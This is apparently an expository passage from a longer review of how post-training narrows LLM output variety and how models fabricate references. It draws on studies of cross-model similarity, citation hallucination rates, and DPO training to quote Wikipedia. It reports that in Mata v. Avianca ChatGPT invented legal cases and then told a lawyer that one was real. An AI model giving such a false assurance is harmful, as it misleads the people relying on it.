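Preference training may itself make a model's output less varied because people prefer text that feels familiar, as Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises their finding that raters tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

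The formula for RLHF's ideal result shows how a mild preference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose it adds α × log(old probability) to the reward of every answer. For answers that are otherwise equally good, the formula then becomes

new probability = (old probability)^(1 + α/β) / Z.

With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 3. Three equally good metaphors that started with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up at 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the raters' taste more accurately. This effect can't fully explain the loss of variety, since Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during SFT, before any preference training.

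Zhang's team also proposed a remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates with coffee jokes. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports tests in which the method worked about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse.

### The same answers from different models

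Different companies' chat models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models. They scored how similar two answers were in meaning; answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

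Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and a rough length, whoever writes them. Using the original answers from 43 of the models, they found that pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time. The figure for all of Jiang's same-request pairs was 61.2%, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggested.

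The river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of those models' answers and in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a reliable sample of human answers, so it isn't clear that the models' answers are less varied than people's would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also increased the variety by changing the prompt. Across 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. This fell to about 35% when the prompt cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, though the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that no change made after training can fix the loss of variety by itself, but they had only tried switching off the model's reasoning, not rewording the prompt.

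Both studies of similarity across models used only chat models. Jiang and colleagues say they haven't established the cause, which could be shared pretraining data as easily as similar post-training.

### Fewer long copies, more short ones

Results from the Creativity Index seem to contradict the evidence on copying. Lu and colleagues found that model output overlapped more with the web after chat training. But in Chen's tests of creative writing, the share of 11-word runs found in the Pile fell by about half between the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the finished Tülu 3.

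The length of the matches probably explains most of the difference. Lu and colleagues start counting at five words, and at 12 words nearly all text is unique, whether a person or a model wrote it. When only matches of at least 11 words were counted, the gap between human writing and OLMo's chat version was only 3.7%. Most of the change in the index must therefore come from shorter runs, which Chen's measure does not count. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, prompts and collections of text.

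The same token probability can make short phrases common and long copies very rare. Suppose chat training raises the probability of each token in a six-token stock phrase from 50% to 80%. At a point where the phrase could begin, the chance that the model writes all of it rises from 1.6% to 26%. But if the probability of each token in a memorised novel falls to 80%, the model will almost never write 50 tokens in a row from it.

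Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety of wording, and their result seems to conflict with the other evidence. Variety of wording in stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think version, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model may have scored low on wording because it repeated itself, since the team sampled it with less randomness than its developers recommend. Their measure also counts the different phrases in a model's answers without considering how common those phrases are elsewhere, and sixteen stories can share hardly any phrases with one another even if most of their phrases are common on the web.

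## References and quotations, where only a copy is correct

A user who asks for a reference, a quotation or a legal case wants words that already exist, so the model has to copy them from memory or from a page. Anything it composes itself is a fabrication. In a story, copying a stock phrase from the web can make the writing duller, but it doesn't make it false.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) as an example of the harm from made-up references. A passenger had sued an airline in New York, and his lawyer submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A brief must cite real cases, although the same text would have been acceptable in a courtroom novel. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was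 a real case, the answer was yes. Kalai and Vempala note that the lawyers believed the cases were real and that the fine was $5,000.

### A famous paper and an obscure one, token by token

"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words", a paper on image recognition, has 12 authors and more than 75,000 citations. Bibliographies nearly always list the names in the same order, so after "Dosovitskiy, A." the model gives "Beyer, L." a probability close to 1. If a reference is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 99.9%, the model will write all of it correctly about 90% of the time. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced this paper's reference with all 12 authors.

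GPT-4.1 did worse with "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", a less famous paper. It gave the right title and first author, X. Ma, but invented the co-authors, venue, volume and page numbers. People mention a paper's title and first author wherever they discuss it, while the other details appear mainly in reference lists. After "Ma, X.," the next item is another surname, and the model spreads its probability over many plausible ones. If it samples a wrong one, it predicts the next token from text that contains the mistake. If the correct token has a probability of 30% at each of ten places in a reference, the chance of getting all ten right is about 1 in 170,000.

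An invented reference looks as professional as a real one because the commas, brackets and abbreviations are the same in every reference, and the model gets them right either way. Bibliographies also don't contain entries where the author says they forgot the details, so a model that has started writing a reference is unlikely to stop.

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist can still consist largely of copied pieces. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing method, GPT-4.1 offered "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The start of the title, the journal's name and some of the authors' names seem to have come from different real publications.

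### Invented references and frequency in the training data

Niimi tested whether a model gives more accurate references for papers that appear more often in its training data, using citation count as a stand-in for that frequency. GPT-4.1 suggested five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and Niimi checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct in every detail, 68 were for real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were for papers that don't exist. Among the references to real papers, similarity to the true reference had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count.

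Niimi also reports that accuracy was about halfway up its range at 90 citations, and that nearly perfect copies began at 1,248. The second number is just the citation count of the least-cited paper in the nearly perfect group, and references to some papers well above it were still wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal and pages for a paper with more than 12,000 citations. It also blended two papers by Ian Goodfellow with almost identical titles, and added a subtitle that belonged to neither. This resembles the interference between similar facts that Kaplan and colleagues found when they taught a model about made-up places.

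An invented paper has no citations to count, so Niimi's correlation covers only papers that exist. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared topics instead. They had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, two on each of three mental disorders, and looked up all 176 references:

| Disorder | References | Invented | Invented (%) |
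|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 | 6 |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 | 28 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 | 29 |

Depression has by far the largest literature of the three disorders. For binge eating disorder, 17% of the references were invented in a general review and 46% in a review of digital treatments, on which there have been only about a dozen trials. For body dysmorphic disorder, however, the general review had the higher rate. There was only one review in each category, so chance could explain much of these differences. Of the 141 real references, 64 contained errors. Many of the invented ones had a working DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, that led to an unrelated article.

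Two larger studies found the same pattern across many models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) examined 69,557 references produced by ten models. The real papers among them had median citation counts of roughly 360 to 1,130, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. The study counted 26.6% of references as invented in AI and language processing, and 50.1% in structural engineering, whose literature is less available online.

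The share of references classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are too high, because over half of the "invented" references closely resembled a real paper. In a spot check of 75 of these near matches, 71 were genuine. Counting near matches as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 331,809 references from 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. The share of invalid references rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Recent papers have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some came out after a model's training data ended. Nearly all the models in the two studies date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may well do better.

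References that recur when a prompt is repeated are also more likely to be real. Naser ran each prompt three times. References that a model gave in only one run were real 28.6% of the time, and those it gave in at least two were real 88.9% of the time. This fits the token-by-token account, because a model samples nearly the same string every time if each token is close to certain, and a different one each time if the probability is spread out. Repeating a prompt is therefore an easy first check on whether a reference is real.

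None of these studies counted how often a paper appears in the training data itself. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound for rare facts doesn't explain invented references, because even an uncited paper usually appears several times in the data, on its authors' CVs, their institutions' websites and various indexes.

Whether a model fabricates references also depends on the request. When Naser's prompts raised the same topics without asking for references, the models gave none in 3,030 replies. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic documents with four AI systems and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. Asking for a fixed number of references can lead a model to fabricate some if it can't reproduce enough real ones, although Xu and colleagues found no consistent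 effect from asking for 30 at a time instead of 10.

### Base and chat versions compared

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, compared a base model with its chat version on this task. They had Qwen3 30B list papers from memory on 50 topics in computer science. With five references per prompt, these are the percentages of correct details:

| Detail | Base | Chat |
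|---|---|---|
| Authors | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| Title | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| Year | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| Venue | 38.9 | 33.0 |
| DOI | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Whole reference | 5.0 | 6.8 |

Chen and colleagues call the difference negligible. Post-training as a whole seems to have neither taught this model many references nor erased many. By contrast, SFT nearly stopped Llama 3.1 8B from continuing books word for word. The two results come from different models and different tasks. A chat model may fail to continue a novel because it no longer treats the text as something to continue, whereas a request for references is an explicit instruction to produce them.

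Both versions had to fill in a fixed form, so the comparison measures what they could recall. It can't show whether chat training makes a model more willing to invent a reference when it could decline, and it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The study does give a hint about one kind of SFT, training on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. A version of Qwen2.5 32B trained this way got 4.0% of references entirely right, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary chat version, mainly because it got far fewer DOIs right.

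Errors in different parts of a reference seem to be largely separate inside the network. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the internal states of Qwen2.5 32B. Each classifier worked well on the part of the reference it was trained on, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92, but was close to chance on the other parts. A model that recalls the title correctly may therefore still get the authors wrong.

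### Training a model to quote

If a model has stored reliable text, preference training can make it quote more of it. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024; presented at NAACL 2025) used DPO to do this. The aim was to make answers easier to check, because a program can quickly find any passage that matches a trusted source.

The researchers started with 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google and had Llama 2 7B Chat write several answers to each. A program scored every answer by the share of its 25-character runs that also occur in Wikipedia. For each question, the researchers chose a pair of answers in which one scored clearly higher, and marked that one as preferred. The two answers had to be within about 10% of each other in length, so that the model wouldn't just learn to write longer or shorter answers. If several pairs qualified, the researchers used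 the one with the highest average score. No person rated the answers, and no step checked whether they were true.

The table gives the quoting score, in percent, before and after training. The base model's version of the training used openings of Wikipedia articles instead of questions.

| Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Google questions | 34.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Questions from a Reddit forum | 26.8 | 41.4 |
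| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | Google questions | 33.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Google questions | 30.0 | 44.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | Continuing Wikipedia articles | 25.7 | 59.2 |

Simpler methods increased quoting less. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *According to*, had shown that a prompt alone can raise or lower quoting, but their best prompt raised Llama 2 7B Chat's score only from 34.9% to 36.2%. Ordinary SFT on the real Wikipedia continuations raised the base model's score only to 29.1%, even though this was the kind of text the model was supposed to quote. The contrast between a preferred and a rejected answer evidently mattered, as it did in ParaPO, which used DPO to train a model to copy less.

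The training also made the model somewhat more truthful. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, and the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. An automatic judge scored these answers, and judges of this kind overstated InstructGPT's gains. But accuracy also rose on the multiple-choice version, which needs no judge, from 30.2% to 32.8%. The model lost between 0.7 and 1.6 points on four tests of general ability.

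In one example, a model was asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards. Before training, it ranked LeBron James first with four and Bill Russell second with five, although that order is contradictory. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, in wording that largely matched Wikipedia.

Even so, this falls short of strict quotation. Twenty-five characters is only about five words, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short matches from a few long ones. A model could join several genuine Wikipedia phrases into a false sentence. The answers also don't mark which words are quoted or where they come from. The gain in truthfulness probably depends on Wikipedia being fairly reliable, so the same training on a worse source could make the model less truthful.

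### Copying from a page in front of the model

A search tool puts the text to be copied into the prompt, so the model no longer needs to have seen a reference hundreds of times in training. But the model still writes the answer token by token, so it can still depart from the retrieved text.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on. They gave each model the title and lead author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete reference. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models still relied heavily on memory. Search may also have been part of the problem, since GPT-5's accuracy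 on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, even though both groups appeared after its training data ended.

A program then fetched each paper's record from a bibliographic database, and the models used these records to correct their references. This raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3%. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the team had used the same program to help build the answer key.

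Models can also invent web links while searching. Rao and colleagues tested 53,090 links from ten systems with web access. Between 3% and 13% of each system's links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1% (from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

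Search can also lead a model to a fabrication that is already online, and an exact copy of it would still be wrong. The blogger aarontay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other people's bibliographies, so an invented reference can get an entry and even citations. Xu and colleagues found the same faulty reference to AugMix, a 2020 paper, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of that faulty reference.
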